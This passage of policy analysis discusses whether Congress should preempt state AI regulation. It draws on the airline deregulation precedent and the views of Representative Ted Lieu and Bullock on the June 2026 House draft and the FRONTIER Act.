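Congress has blocked state rules while cutting federal ones before. In 1978 it deregulated the airlines and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services." LawAI cites this precedent but notes that it was far narrower than the 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI models and systems in general. Congress also kept federal safety rules for aircraft, so the airline example supports leaving prices to the market but not leaving catastrophic risk without a regulator.

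Others favor federal rules but would not give up state laws for just any federal law. Saxena (2025) reported that Representative Ted Lieu said in December 2025 that regulating state by state was "not ideal," but that the state laws could not "simply be replaced with nothing." Bullock called the June 2026 House draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

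Bullock objected to the breadth of the draft's preemption. He expected courts to judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording, so the draft could have blocked child-safety laws that companies could obey only by changing how they trained their models. It could also have blocked stronger laws that states might pass over the following three years, as the risks became clearer. Bullock would accept narrower preemption, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replaced state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act, introduced that July, came closer to this.

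Bullock also criticized people who rejected the House draft outright. He argued that without a statute, federal officials will deal with dangerous models case by case, using powers Congress designed for other purposes, as they did when they restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June.
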